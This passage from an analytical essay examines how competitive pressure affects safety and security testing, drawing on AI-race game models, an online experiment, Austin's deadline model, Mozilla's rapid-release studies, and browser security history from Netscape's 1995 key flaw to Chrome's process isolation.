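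Trust alone would not be enough if the firms met only once, because each would still gain 5 by rushing while the other tested. Firms usually release product after product, however. Suppose each firm tests for long until the other rushes, and then tests briefly from that point on. A firm that rushes gains 5 once and loses 15 on every later release, so it should hold back unless it cares very little about later releases. (In this example, it is enough that it values each release at a quarter or more of the one before.)

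Cooperation on testing only works if a firm can tell that its rival has cut its testing. Release dates are public, but the time spent on testing usually isn't, and an early release may just mean that the rival worked faster. Openness about testing can support cooperation, even though openness about capability makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A company could in principle publish how long it tested a product without revealing how good its next one will be.

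Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a shared disaster doesn't give firms a reason for care once a race is under way. The two-firm example can be extended with a loss D that hits both firms if either of them tests briefly, perhaps because one scandal turns the public against the whole industry. If the rival is going to rush, a firm earns 30 − D by rushing and 25 − D by testing for a long time. It rushes however large D is, because it suffers the loss either way.

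If the firm expects its rival to test for long, though, it compares 50 − D with 45 and holds back if D is above 5. It is then stable for both firms to be careful, and also for both to rush. Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches the more hopeful result for a race that has not begun, provided the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model, by contrast, starts with the rival already racing. Both papers are about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but the same logic applies to any loss that one firm's carelessness causes its competitors.

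*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, disputing that racing is in a country's or company's interest at all. It argues, among other things, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival is sure to match whatever a firm does, the firm is choosing between 45 and 30, so it should test for a long time. The decision therefore depends heavily on how rivals react to each other.

### An experiment with paired players

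Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, measured how people react to a rival. They based their game on models like the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while careless ones run a risk. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

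In each round, a player chose either a safe step, which moved the company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it by 1.5. Unsafe steps also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, an unsafe step earned 2.4 points and a safe one 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

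The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything he or she had earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. If the winner had always played unsafe, the probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Playing unsafe only half the time halved that probability.

The next table shows what players could expect to earn over the average nine rounds if neither ever changed course.

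| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player who has to stick to one choice does best by matching the rival. But players could change their choice, which made constant safety a weak strategy because one unsafe step in nine rounds could beat a rival who always played safe. In the 60 percent group, that step carried a risk of only about 7 percent.

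The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the share of unsafe choices was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and its players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. Lower risk may not explain how this group differed, because 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices appears in a simple comparison but is no longer statistically significant in the regressions, which control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

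Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step if their rival had just done so. This result gets the most attention in the paper, but the researchers found it through exploratory analysis after their planned tests had failed. The coefficient is about 0.6, which means the odds of an unsafe choice rose by a factor of about 1.8. A player otherwise equally likely to pick either step would choose the unsafe one about 65 percent of the time.

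The estimated strength of this copying depends on the statistical model. In the model the researchers registered in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs of players being more reckless overall than others. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from pairs in which both players took risks throughout, rather than from one player reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal.

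The evidence that being ahead or behind matters is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. After a player's own unsafe step, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

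The experiment can show how people respond to a rival's choices and position, but not whether having a rival makes them less careful, because no group played without one. Players also saw every move their rival made, whereas a software company sees when its rival ships but has to guess how much testing the rival did. A company might copy a rival's short release schedule without knowing that the rival had doubled its testing staff.

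The players were individuals with a couple of pounds at stake and two minutes to decide, with no security team to object and no customers to sue. A company's release gate might stop it from copying a reckless rival, though executives whose jobs depend on market share might be keener to copy than someone playing for £2. Applying the coefficient to companies would therefore be a mistake. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that carelessness can spread between competitors, even when the person taking the risk bears the loss.

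### When customers pay and when advertisers pay

Competition for customers also affects how much firms spend on security, even if their launch dates are fixed. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) compares two firms that charge their customers with two firms that give their products away and earn money from advertising. Each firm decides what share of its vulnerabilities to fix. Hackers prefer the product with more users, because breaking into it yields more. Savvy customers can see how secure each product is, and the rest ignore the risk.

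Let h be what hackers gain per customer, k the cost of security, Δ the damage a breach does to the firm, L the damage to each customer and μ the share of savvy customers (this μ has nothing to do with the one in the AI race). The best share of vulnerabilities to fix, counting everyone's losses except the hackers', is

h(2Δ + L)/(2k + h(2Δ + L))

Firms that compete on price fix a share of only

h(4Δ − μL)/(6k + h(4Δ − μL))

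If h, k, Δ and L are all 1 and half the customers are savvy, the firms fix about 37 percent of their vulnerabilities when they should fix 60 percent. Part of the gap exists because they ignore some of their customers' losses, and the rest because better security would push prices down. Savvy customers are wary of a popular product because it attracts hackers, so a firm wins fewer of them by cutting its price, and prices stay high. Better security makes popularity less of a problem and lowers the firm's expected losses on each extra customer. Both changes encourage price cuts, so the firms hold back on security to avoid a price war.

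This makes security worse when customers are savvy. With the same numbers, firms fix 40 percent of vulnerabilities if no customers are savvy and 33 percent if all are. The effect can reverse if better security attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing, but firms still spend too little on security in the cases calculated. A monopolist, by contrast, can choose the best level of security because customers will pay it more for a safer product. Adding a second firm makes security worse, and adding a third reduces the problem somewhat.

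When the product is free, a firm can't start a price war, and better security becomes a way to take savvy users from its rival. Two such firms spend more on security than a monopolist would, and they may even spend too much. With h, k, Δ and L at 1, this happens if

μ(R − 0.32) > τ − b

where R is the advertising revenue from each user, τ measures how different the products seem to users, and b is the benefit users get from each other's presence. If τ − b is 1 and half the users are savvy, R has to be above about 2.3. If only a tenth are savvy, it has to be above about 10. de Cornière and Taylor expect most users of free products to know little about security, so they think overspending is likely only when the products are close substitutes.

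Evidence from real markets is mixed. A 2010 study by Arora and colleagues linked more competition to faster patches, while a 2019 study by Jo found the opposite. Both concern repairs after release. The model includes no launch date or reward for being first, so a firm could follow its spending guidance and still ship too early.

Chatbots don't fit either case exactly. Charging by usage, as when a business pays for the amount of text a chatbot processes, is closest to competition on price. Business buyers are also more likely to have security staff, and in the basic version of the economic model, firms invest less in security when buyers have such staff. That conclusion seems doubtful while many businesses are still deciding whether to use chatbots, because better security could help persuade them. Firms will probably still underspend on security, but knowledgeable buyers may well reduce the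 underspending.

If rival developers all charge about the same monthly subscription fee and rarely change it, they compete on everything except price. Although the customer pays it, the fee then works like advertising revenue because each user brings in a fixed sum. This gives a developer more reason to attract careful subscribers with better security. If a developer starts discounting to win subscribers, the incentive to underspend on security returns.

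A free chatbot with advertising fits the second case most closely, though probably few of its users are savvy. Developers would have to see security as a selling point, and some users would have to be able to tell a well-tested chatbot from a poorly tested one. If no users can, μ is zero and the model predicts that developers will spend too little here as well.

A developer that sells the same model in all three ways can't test it separately for each group of customers, so the strongest of these incentives may decide how well it tests the model for everyone. Even then, savvy customers push only for protection against harm to themselves. They have good reason to leave a chatbot that leaks their files through prompt injection, but much less reason to leave one that a stranger can jailbreak to write malware, because the victims will mostly be other people.

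## How fixed launch dates and fast release cycles affect testing inside a company

The models so far treat a firm as a single decision-maker that weighs more testing against lost sales. In a real company, managers set the launch date, developers use up most of the schedule, and testers get whatever time is left. Pressure from a rival can therefore shorten testing even if nobody at the company decides to test less.

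### How testing absorbs a delay

Suppose a company hears that a rival is about to launch and announces its own product for a date 20 weeks away. The plan gives developers 14 weeks to write the software and testers the last 6, but writing it takes 18 weeks. If the company keeps its date, the testers have 2 weeks. A development overrun of less than a third has cut testing time by two-thirds.

In the release-time formula, with 100 flaws at the start and b at 0.1, six weeks of testing would leave about 55 flaws and two weeks would leave about 82. These estimates are optimistic because the schedule must also include time for repairs. If a repair and its retest take a week, testers have only one useful week in a two-week schedule, compared with five in a six-week schedule.

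The company could make up the lost tester-hours by expanding the team from five to fifteen. But the ten newcomers would have to learn the product from colleagues who are already short of time. Frederick Brooks made this problem famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* with his rule that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a review of 102 papers by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), cites an estimate that 60 to 80 percent of software projects overrun. The reviewers conclude that time pressure usually comes from bad estimates of how long the work will take. Some of these estimates are hardly honest mistakes. For example, programmers at one company admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and the customer wanted.

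Hurried developers also tend to skip their own checks. In one survey described by Kuutila and colleagues, 75 percent of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software. The code then reaches the testers late and in worse condition, so they need more than the planned six weeks but have less time than that.

### Why a tighter deadline can reduce shortcuts

Robert Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. They can take shortcuts that make work look finished but leave faults their manager can't see. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts Austin's example from a new factory. The developers were behind schedule, so they took a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system,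 by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

Managers often add slack to deadlines to keep developers from taking shortcuts. Austin argues that slack doesn't always preserve quality, and that aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts because missing a deadline carries little stigma when everyone misses theirs.

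Some invented numbers show how this could work. Two developers each sometimes get an impossible deadline. A developer who admits to being late loses 10 points of reputation if the other finishes on time, and none if both are late. Taking a shortcut is as bad as losing 4 points, because of the risk of discovery and the discomfort of doing bad work. Suppose the other developer never takes shortcuts. If 20 percent of deadlines are impossible, the other developer finishes on time 80 percent of the time, so admitting to being late loses 8 points on average and the shortcut is the better choice. If 70 percent are impossible, admitting it loses only 3 points on average, so the developer asks for more time.

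When fewer than 60 percent of deadlines are impossible to meet, developers take a shortcut on every task whose deadline is impossible. Adding enough slack to reduce impossible deadlines from 50 to 10 percent therefore also reduces shortcuts from 50 to 10 percent of tasks. If impossible deadlines rise above 60 percent, developers stop taking shortcuts.

However, if the other developer takes shortcuts, that developer always appears to be on time, and a developer who admits to being late loses the full 10 no matter how tight the deadlines are. Both developers may then keep taking shortcuts. Derek Jones, who summarises Austin's game on his blog *The Shape of Code*, also finds two equilibria.

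Honesty is harder to achieve in security work because a vulnerability may stay hidden for years, and by then few people will remember who wrote the code. If a developer loses only 1 instead of 4 by taking a shortcut, 90 percent of deadlines must be impossible before honesty is the developer's better choice.

Austin advises separating the deadline from the estimate. In the 20-week example, a manager could ask developers to aim for 12 weeks, privately plan for 18, and promise customers a launch in 24, which keeps all six weeks of testing. This works only if the developers can miss their target without much shame, whereas missing a public launch date embarrasses the whole company. Austin's result therefore does not support announcing an impossible launch date and cutting testing time when development runs late.

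### What happened in projects under pressure

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, proposed that pressure helps up to a point and then does harm. Using data on 66 projects, they measured schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time removed in negotiations with the customer. If the company estimated 20 weeks and the customer negotiated that down to 16, the pressure was 20 percent.

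Budget pressure followed the expected curve, but schedule pressure did not. According to Kuutila and colleagues, projects under more schedule pressure were shorter and took less work across the full range of pressure, although the result for work was weaker (p = 0.07). They also had more defects for their size, with a correlation of 0.51, while projects under more budget pressure had fewer. These simple correlations don't account for other differences between the projects. An earlier study, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), found that schedule pressure also followed the curve and had no significant effect on quality.

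Kuutila and colleagues counted findings on the effects of time pressure from company data and experiments. Seven papers found that time pressure made work more efficient, two found that it did so up to a point, and two found the opposite. Nine found lower quality and three found higher quality. Two of those three results were so weak that they could easily be due to chance, and the third was Nan and Harter's correlation for budget pressure. This count gives doubtful results the same weight as solid ones, and at least one of the nine was also doubtful (p = 0.4).

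The effect of time pressure on defects varies a good deal. In a study of distributed software projects, the expected number of defects was 47 percent higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. At one telecom company, staff named time pressure as the root cause of 40 percent of defects overall, 70 percent of mistakes in algorithms, and 17 percent of missing or wrong functions.

Most of the simulation models that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed are built on the assumption that a compressed schedule increases the total work, but most of the measured projects took less. Part of the difference may be skipped work rather than greater efficiency. A team that skips a week of testing saves that week, but the flaws it misses lead to costs later, either in the maintenance budget or for customers.

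In one experiment in the review, people testing software by hand under time pressure each found fewer defects but more per hour. The researchers calculated that combining several hurried testers could find 71 percent more defects for the same effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. A company whose test window has shrunk by four weeks could benefit from this if it can find more testers who already know the product. The approach may help less with vulnerabilities that take one person several days to reach, since many short sessions may all stop before getting there.

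### Letting a late feature wait

A company can also fix the release date and let the contents vary. If it releases a new version every six weeks, a feature that is four weeks late can go into the next version and still get all its testing. The delay is much shorter than under a yearly schedule, where a feature that misses the date by a day may have to wait a year.

Mozilla switched its web browser, Firefox, to a rapid release cycle in 2011, partly because Google's Chrome released new versions quickly and was taking Firefox's users. Baker (2011) of Mozilla explained in *rapid release process* that finished features had sometimes waited nearly a year for a release. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post from inside Mozilla, reports that developers felt less pressure to rush in "half-baked features" before each cut-off. Security reviews also happened earlier and more regularly, since reviewers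 no longer faced twenty in one month.

Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but each version took 18 weeks to go through three stages: six weeks in development, six in a stage called Aurora, where developers disabled features that needed more work, and six in beta. Mozilla worked on several versions at once, each at a different stage. Before a version's general release, about 100,000 people used it in development, a million in Aurora and 10 million in beta.

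Fast cycles don't guarantee that finished work reaches users sooner. Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay* that Firefox's rapid releases tended to favour fixes from the current cycle, while its older, slower releases tended to work through the backlog. Fast cycles also depend on managers being willing to let a feature wait. Once they announce it for a particular version, it has a fixed launch date again.

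### Bugs and crashes in Firefox

In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared Firefox versions 3.6 and 4, which were released on a yearly cycle, with versions 5 to 9, which were released on a faster one. They adjusted bug counts for the length of each cycle, because people report more bugs in a version that stays in use longer. They found no significant difference in bugs reported after release (p = 0.3) or in daily crashes (p = 0.73). But when the faster releases crashed, they did so sooner after the user had started them.

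The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6, but developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing. Some of the apparent speedup may be due to the study's timing. Version 9 came out in December 2011 and the study appeared the next year, so bugs that took a very long time to fix were less likely to be included in the figures for the newer versions. Khomh and colleagues also looked only at bugs linked to crashes, so they would not have counted a vulnerability that exposes a user's passwords without causing a crash.

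After Mozilla switched to releasing a new browser version every six weeks, users updated faster, which helped security because old versions may contain flaws that newer ones have fixed. Nearly 20 percent of users stayed on outdated versions for a long time. Many of them worked at companies that couldn't check new versions that often, and Mozilla eventually gave such organisations an edition with less frequent releases.

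### More test runs on fewer things

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2015), Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied 312,502 test results from Litmus, the system in which Mozilla's staff and volunteers recorded mostly manual tests. The results covered five versions on the old release cycle and nine on the new one. The researchers also interviewed a Mozilla test engineer. The medians below include the small updates between major versions.

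| Median per release | Old cycle | Rapid cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day | 51 | 127 |
| Testers per day | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Average time from test to release, as a share of the cycle | 36% | 20% |

The extra test runs covered less of the browser. Testers used almost 1,100 different tests on version 4, 270 on version 5 and about 100 on version 12. The engineer said that to survive the time constraints, "we've had to cut the fat", and that the team now focused on the areas most likely to fail. He considered this narrowness a strength.

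The engineer was less happy about losing volunteers. Litmus recorded 6,010 different testers across the old releases and only 105 across the new ones. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors, but a small professional team uses fewer kinds of computer than thousands of volunteers do. As a result, he said, Mozilla often heard about problems only after release.

The shorter cycle explains some of these changes better than the new way of working does. After Mäntylä and colleagues controlled for release length and for changes over time, the increase in daily test runs was no longer significant, but the fall in testers and in different tests remained. Mozilla had also automated some tests, including those for different languages, and Litmus didn't record all of that work, so the drop in coverage is probably smaller than it looks. Most of these tests checked that features such as the Back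 button still worked, so the records are little help in judging how hard anyone searched for vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerabilities in new and old code

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) examined vulnerabilities using an unusually good comparison. Mozilla's slower edition for organisations started from the same code as a rapid release, then received little except security patches for about a year. Rapid releases added 290,000 lines of code on average, and updates to the slower edition added 4,700.

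The rapid releases had 465 known vulnerabilities, against 420 in the slower edition over the same period, and all but 45 affected both. An organisation that avoided new features therefore avoided only about a tenth of the disclosed vulnerabilities. The difference should have been much larger if new code were the main source of trouble. Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, and that frequent changes keep making them start again.

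The evidence for their broader claim, that rapid releases did not increase the rate of disclosure, is weaker. By their own figures, disclosures rose from an average of 22 vulnerabilities every six weeks before the switch to 30 afterwards, an increase of more than a third. They point out that most of these flaws were in older code. Perhaps more people were looking for flaws, in which case the new cycle may not have caused the increase.

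Disclosures within six weeks are also a poor measure of how safe new code is. It took twelve weeks, until version 21, for 70 percent of 35 vulnerabilities that first appeared in version 19 to become public. Flaws in new Firefox code could go uncounted because nobody had found them yet, as happened for years with many flaws in OpenBSD, or because an attacker had found one and kept it secret.

The Firefox studies are easier to reconcile because testers can cover less of a browser without any early rise in crashes or known vulnerabilities. Millions of beta users catch the crashes, and the vulnerabilities take longer to surface. Clark and colleagues see that delay as protection against attackers, which it is for a while, but it also means that a company can cut its security testing and see no bad results for several releases.

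All three studies examined the same case, Firefox's move to a six-week release cycle. Mozilla kept twelve weeks of Aurora and beta testing between development and release, so the findings may not apply to a company that adopts the six-week cycle without that testing period.

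## Web browsers: what rivalry did to security from 1994 onwards

Mozilla moved to six-week releases in 2011, 17 years after browser competition began. Two companies competed at first. One of them then held almost all the users for several years, until new rivals arrived and competition resumed. If competitive pressure were the main cause of poor security, users should have been safest during the years without it.

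### Netscape's weak keys

When Netscape Communications announced version 1.0 of its Navigator browser in December 1994, it promised the first complete, secure system for doing business over the internet (Netscape, 1994). The promise rested on the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), Netscape's method of encrypting what a browser and a website send each other, such as a credit card number. According to *The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications*, an essay by Peter posted to a cryptography mailing list, somebody broke the first version of SSL ten minutes after it was unveiled.

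In September 1995 Goldberg and Wagner, two PhD students at Berkeley, found that Navigator itself also had a serious flaw. SSL encrypts each connection with a secret key, which must be a number nobody can guess. A computer cannot calculate a truly random number, so it starts from an unpredictable value, called a seed, and scrambles it into something longer. Anyone who learns the seed can repeat the calculation and get the key. Goldberg and Wagner report in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* that on Unix computers Navigator made its seed from the time of day and two identification numbers that the operating system gives to running programs.

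An attacker with an account on the same computer could look up both numbers with a standard command. He could also work out the time to within a second by watching the network traffic. That left only the microseconds, which had a million possible values. At the start of each connection, the browser sent another number made from the same seed, without encrypting it. The attacker could try the million possible seeds until one produced that number, then calculate the key. This took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time.

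An attacker without an account had more to guess, but there were still at most 2^47 possible seeds, or about 140 trillion. The American edition of Navigator nominally used keys with 2^128 possible values. The identification numbers were also fairly predictable, and on some machines a bounced email revealed a recent one. Goldberg and Wagner thought a remote attacker could succeed in minutes.

More ordinary testing would probably have missed this flaw, because the browser worked normally even with an insecure key. Beta users had nothing to report, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes would not have found the problem. A cryptographer reading the few lines of code that made the seed would have had a much better chance, since the field already knew how easily programmers make mistakes in generating seeds. Jim Bidzos of the encryption company RSA Data Security said he had offered to review Netscape's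 security before the first release, and that Netscape had declined.

The dates don't fit well with a race against Microsoft as the cause, since Microsoft released Internet Explorer in August 1995, eight months after Navigator 1.0. Netscape may well have been hurrying to be first in a new market, but Bidzos gave no reason for the refusal, and he may not have been impartial, since his company sold encryption software.

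### A repair and a bounty

Netscape reacted quickly once the flaw was public. On 25 September, about a week after the news broke, *Security Update news release* (Jeff, 1995), posted by a Netscape employee, announced that a repair was ready for beta release. The update also fixed a second flaw, a memory error called a stack overflow. Outside experts were reviewing the repair, and Netscape was putting the new code online for anyone to examine. "They're asking us to review it this time," Bidzos said. But Netscape kept the rest of its security code private, and Goldberg and Wagner complained that outsiders still could not check it.

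Outsiders were also starting to offer money for flaws. On 19 September sameer (1995), in *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*, announced that a small internet provider in Berkeley would reward people who exposed flaws in software advertised as secure. Three weeks later Netscape launched its own reward scheme with the announcement *Bugs Bounty* (1995), which invited users to hunt for bugs in the beta versions of Navigator 2.0. According to Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, a severe security flaw earned $1,000, and smaller bugs earned Netscape merchandise.

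The bounty gave beta users a reason to look for vulnerabilities and added hours of testing before release without changing the release date. But $1,000 was not much for weeks of skilled work, and bounty hunters did not have the source code. Without it, Goldberg and Wagner had to reconstruct the key-generation code by hand from the finished program.

Netscape had marketed its browser as secure, and after two students embarrassed the company, it used the bounty and the outside reviews to regain customers' trust. Competition was at most an indirect cause. A rival makes such an embarrassment more damaging, because customers who lose faith in one browser can switch to another.

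### Testing during the race with Microsoft

Microsoft started behind in the browser market. *Product-Development Practices That Work* notes that the first two versions of Internet Explorer relied heavily on licensed technology. But Ben Slivka, who managed the first three versions, said those projects had no budget constraint.

In mid-1998 Netscape's browser division had about 110 programmers and 50 testers, far fewer testers than Microsoft used. The testers had to check the browser on about 20 versions of various operating systems. A new browser version went through an internal release and then up to three public betas, each of which took about six weeks to prepare. Final testing took two or three weeks.

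The contest also changed what Netscape had to test. Three-quarters of the way through work on Communicator 4.0, the 1997 successor to Navigator, Netscape added Netcaster, a feature that delivered web content to users without their requesting it. Microsoft was working on something similar, and Debby Meredith, who headed browser development at Netscape, said, "We wanted to preempt them." Netcaster never appeared in the written specification, and its first version worked poorly. Features added this late got much less testing than those built early.

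A company can respond to a rival in this way without changing the launch date. If it adds an untested feature four weeks before release, that feature gets only four weeks of testing, even though most of the product has had the full test period.

Netscape had no general rule for how closely developers should check each other's code. One or two senior developers usually reviewed every change, but only around the last beta. The early Internet Explorer teams reviewed code whenever a developer added it, even though they worked to shorter schedules than other Microsoft groups. A company in a hurry can evidently do more checking than its rival if it can afford the staff.

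Netscape also sold server software to businesses, which disliked instability. Its server teams sometimes spent nine months on planning alone, and they relied less on public betas and more on intensive trials with selected customers. The browser teams worked for the same company in the same years, so the server teams' greater care probably had a lot to do with their customers.

Nearly all of this testing checked whether features worked. Neither company published the hours it spent looking for vulnerabilities, so the staffing figures can't show which browser was more secure.

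### Internet Explorer 6 and the missing race

Microsoft included Internet Explorer in Windows, and by the end of the 1990s the browser had overtaken Netscape, which the internet provider AOL bought in 1999. At its peak, Internet Explorer had over 90 percent of users. Microsoft released version 6 in August 2001 and did not release version 7 until October 2006.

With no rival to beat to market, Microsoft could have spent the time making its browser harder to attack, but Internet Explorer 6 became notorious for its flaws. In June 2004 criminals used some of them to infect the computers of people who visited ordinary websites, and the US government's computer emergency team suggested switching to another browser as one defence.

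Microsoft still did some work on security. It kept patching the browser, halted work on Windows in 2002 to look for flaws, and released an update to Windows XP in August 2004 that restricted what web pages could do. But it didn't announce Internet Explorer 7 until February 2005, three months after Mozilla released Firefox 1.0. The timing suggests that Firefox influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it, because Microsoft was also busy with the next version of Windows.

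The release-time formula does not cover this case because it assumes the vendor already intends to ship a product. A dominant vendor loses little by delaying a release, so it should test for longer, but it also has little reason to start work on a new version at all. Any security improvement that needs a new design then has to wait, however many patches the vendor releases for the old version.

Mozilla had far less money than Microsoft but was already competing on security. In August 2004 it introduced a bounty for security bugs and asked supporters to help pay for it. According to Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth would match the first $5,000 of donations. Microsoft could easily have afforded this sum, so its lack of a similar scheme at the time had little to do with cost.

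### Chrome

Google released Chrome in September 2008 and promoted it partly on security. In a 2009 announcement quoted in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), Google named "speed, simplicity and security" as the browser's key aspects. Two of Chrome's design features supported its security.

The first was *process isolation*. The code that interprets whatever a website sends to a browser is large and complicated. In an older browser, a flaw in that code could let an attacker do anything the user could do on the computer, including reading files and installing programs. Chrome ran this code in separate processes with very few rights. These processes had to request files from the main part of the browser, which could deny the request.

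An attacker who wanted to take over the computer therefore usually needed two flaws, one in the page-handling code and another that let him out of the restricted process. Anderson's attacker needed only one. If an attacker has a one in five chance of finding each flaw within a year, and the two searches are independent, his chance of finding both is one in 25. Process isolation thus improves the defender's odds without anyone having to find more bugs.

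It is also a step towards the small, checkable security core that Anderson doubted vendors would build, and Google could do this without requiring changes to most websites. The early design protected the user's computer much better than it protected one website's data from another, and Google did not turn on stronger separation between sites for most desktop users until 2018.

The second feature was automatic updating. Chrome downloaded new versions in the background and switched to them when the user restarted the browser, so users no longer had to remember to install patches. Some machines remain exposed even with automatic updates, because updating one copy of vulnerable code does not patch the others. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on 8.4 million Windows computers, points to machines with several installations of a program, or several programs that share the same vulnerable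 code.

Chrome's rivals matched its automatic updates fairly soon, with Mozilla and Microsoft both moving to quieter automatic updates in 2012. Process isolation took longer, although Microsoft had part of it before Chrome appeared. Internet Explorer 7 ran with reduced rights on Windows Vista, and test versions of Internet Explorer 8 already put tabs in separate processes. Firefox began moving ordinary users to separate processes for web pages only in August 2016, eight years after Chrome's launch. Mozilla had to rebuild much of the browser to do it, and many add-ons needed changes.

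Competition can improve security when a rival makes it a selling point, but the improvement may take most of a decade to reach everyone. It is unclear how much its security helped Chrome win users. Chrome had 53 percent of the market by 2017, but it was also fast, and Google could advertise it on the most visited page on the web.

Automatic updating gets patches to users sooner, but it also makes flaws cheaper to fix after release, so vendors have less reason to test for long beforehand.

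### A model of browsers competing on security

The history suggests that two competing browsers are better for security than one. Arrah-Marie Jo, an economist, built a model to study whether a fifth or sixth would help too. Browsers are free, so their makers can't compete on price, and in the model they compete only on security.

Each of n browser makers chooses a level of security, s, at a cost of φs²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A user brings in revenue of a, mostly from search advertising. A share B of all users is loyal and never switches. The rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to security, so a browser twice as secure as its only rival gets two-thirds of them. If b is a firm's own share of loyal users and S is the sum of all the firms' security levels, its profit is

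a(b + (1 − B)s/S) − φs²/2

Each firm raises s until the revenue from the extra users no longer covers the extra cost. That happens at

s* = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

With a/φ set to 1, the formula gives these levels of security:

| Loyal users | One firm | Two firms | Four firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (B = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Half (B = 0.5) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
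| Three-quarters (B = 0.75) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because everyone needs a browser and it has no rivals to win users from. A second firm gives both a reason to spend. After that, each new firm reduces security, because there is less to gain from being better. If one of two equal firms improves its security by 10 percent, its share of the users who are willing to switch rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, while the same improvement by one of ten equal firms raises its share from 10 to 10.9 percent.

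This has the same structure as the two-firm race described earlier, except that the firms compete by spending on security instead of by shipping sooner, so users benefit. Neither firm gains any users, because the other matches its spending. If a and φ are both 1, two firms with no loyal users each earn 0.375, but they would each earn 0.5 if neither spent anything on security.

Loyal users weaken the effect. If three-quarters of users will stay whatever happens, firms compete for the remaining quarter and security falls by half. Two firms with that many loyal users between them provide less security than ten firms with none. This fits Internet Explorer 6 reasonably well. Many people used it because it came with their computer, and some companies had built internal websites that worked only with it.

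The model explains the challengers less well. A firm's own loyal users bring in the same money whatever it does, so they don't affect its decision, and only the total share B matters. A dominant firm and its small rival therefore choose the same level of security. Jo concludes that a highly dominant firm does less as its market share grows, but in the model its rivals also do less. Mozilla in 2004 and Google in 2008 must have seen something to gain that the formula leaves out.

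Jo also has to assume that users can judge how secure a browser is, though many can't. The model leaves out speed and ease of use, which users can judge within minutes.

### How quickly browser makers sent out patches

To test the model, Jo collected 586 browser vulnerabilities that vendors learned about and patched between 2007 and 2016. They came from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, and from two commercial programmes that buy flaws from researchers and report them to the vendor. These programmes record the date they told the vendor, which is usually kept secret, so Jo could count the days from report to patch. Patches took 100 days on average and 302 at most.

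Jo found that a vendor with one fewer rival released its patch about 5 days sooner, after allowing for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the vendor and the general trend over time. This main result matches the model's prediction for markets with more than one firm, but the standard error implies a range from less than 1 day to about 10. Other differences were much larger, with Mozilla patching about 25 days sooner than Microsoft, other things being equal.

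Even the 5-day figure warrants caution. Jo counts any browser with more than 0.5 percent of the market as a competitor, so the number of competitors falls by one when a niche browser slips from 0.6 to 0.4 percent. That number is also the same for every flaw reported in a given quarter, and ten years contain only 40 quarters, so the data include far fewer independent measurements of competition than 586 flaws might suggest. The effects of other changes at Microsoft or Google over those years could also be mistaken for effects of competition.

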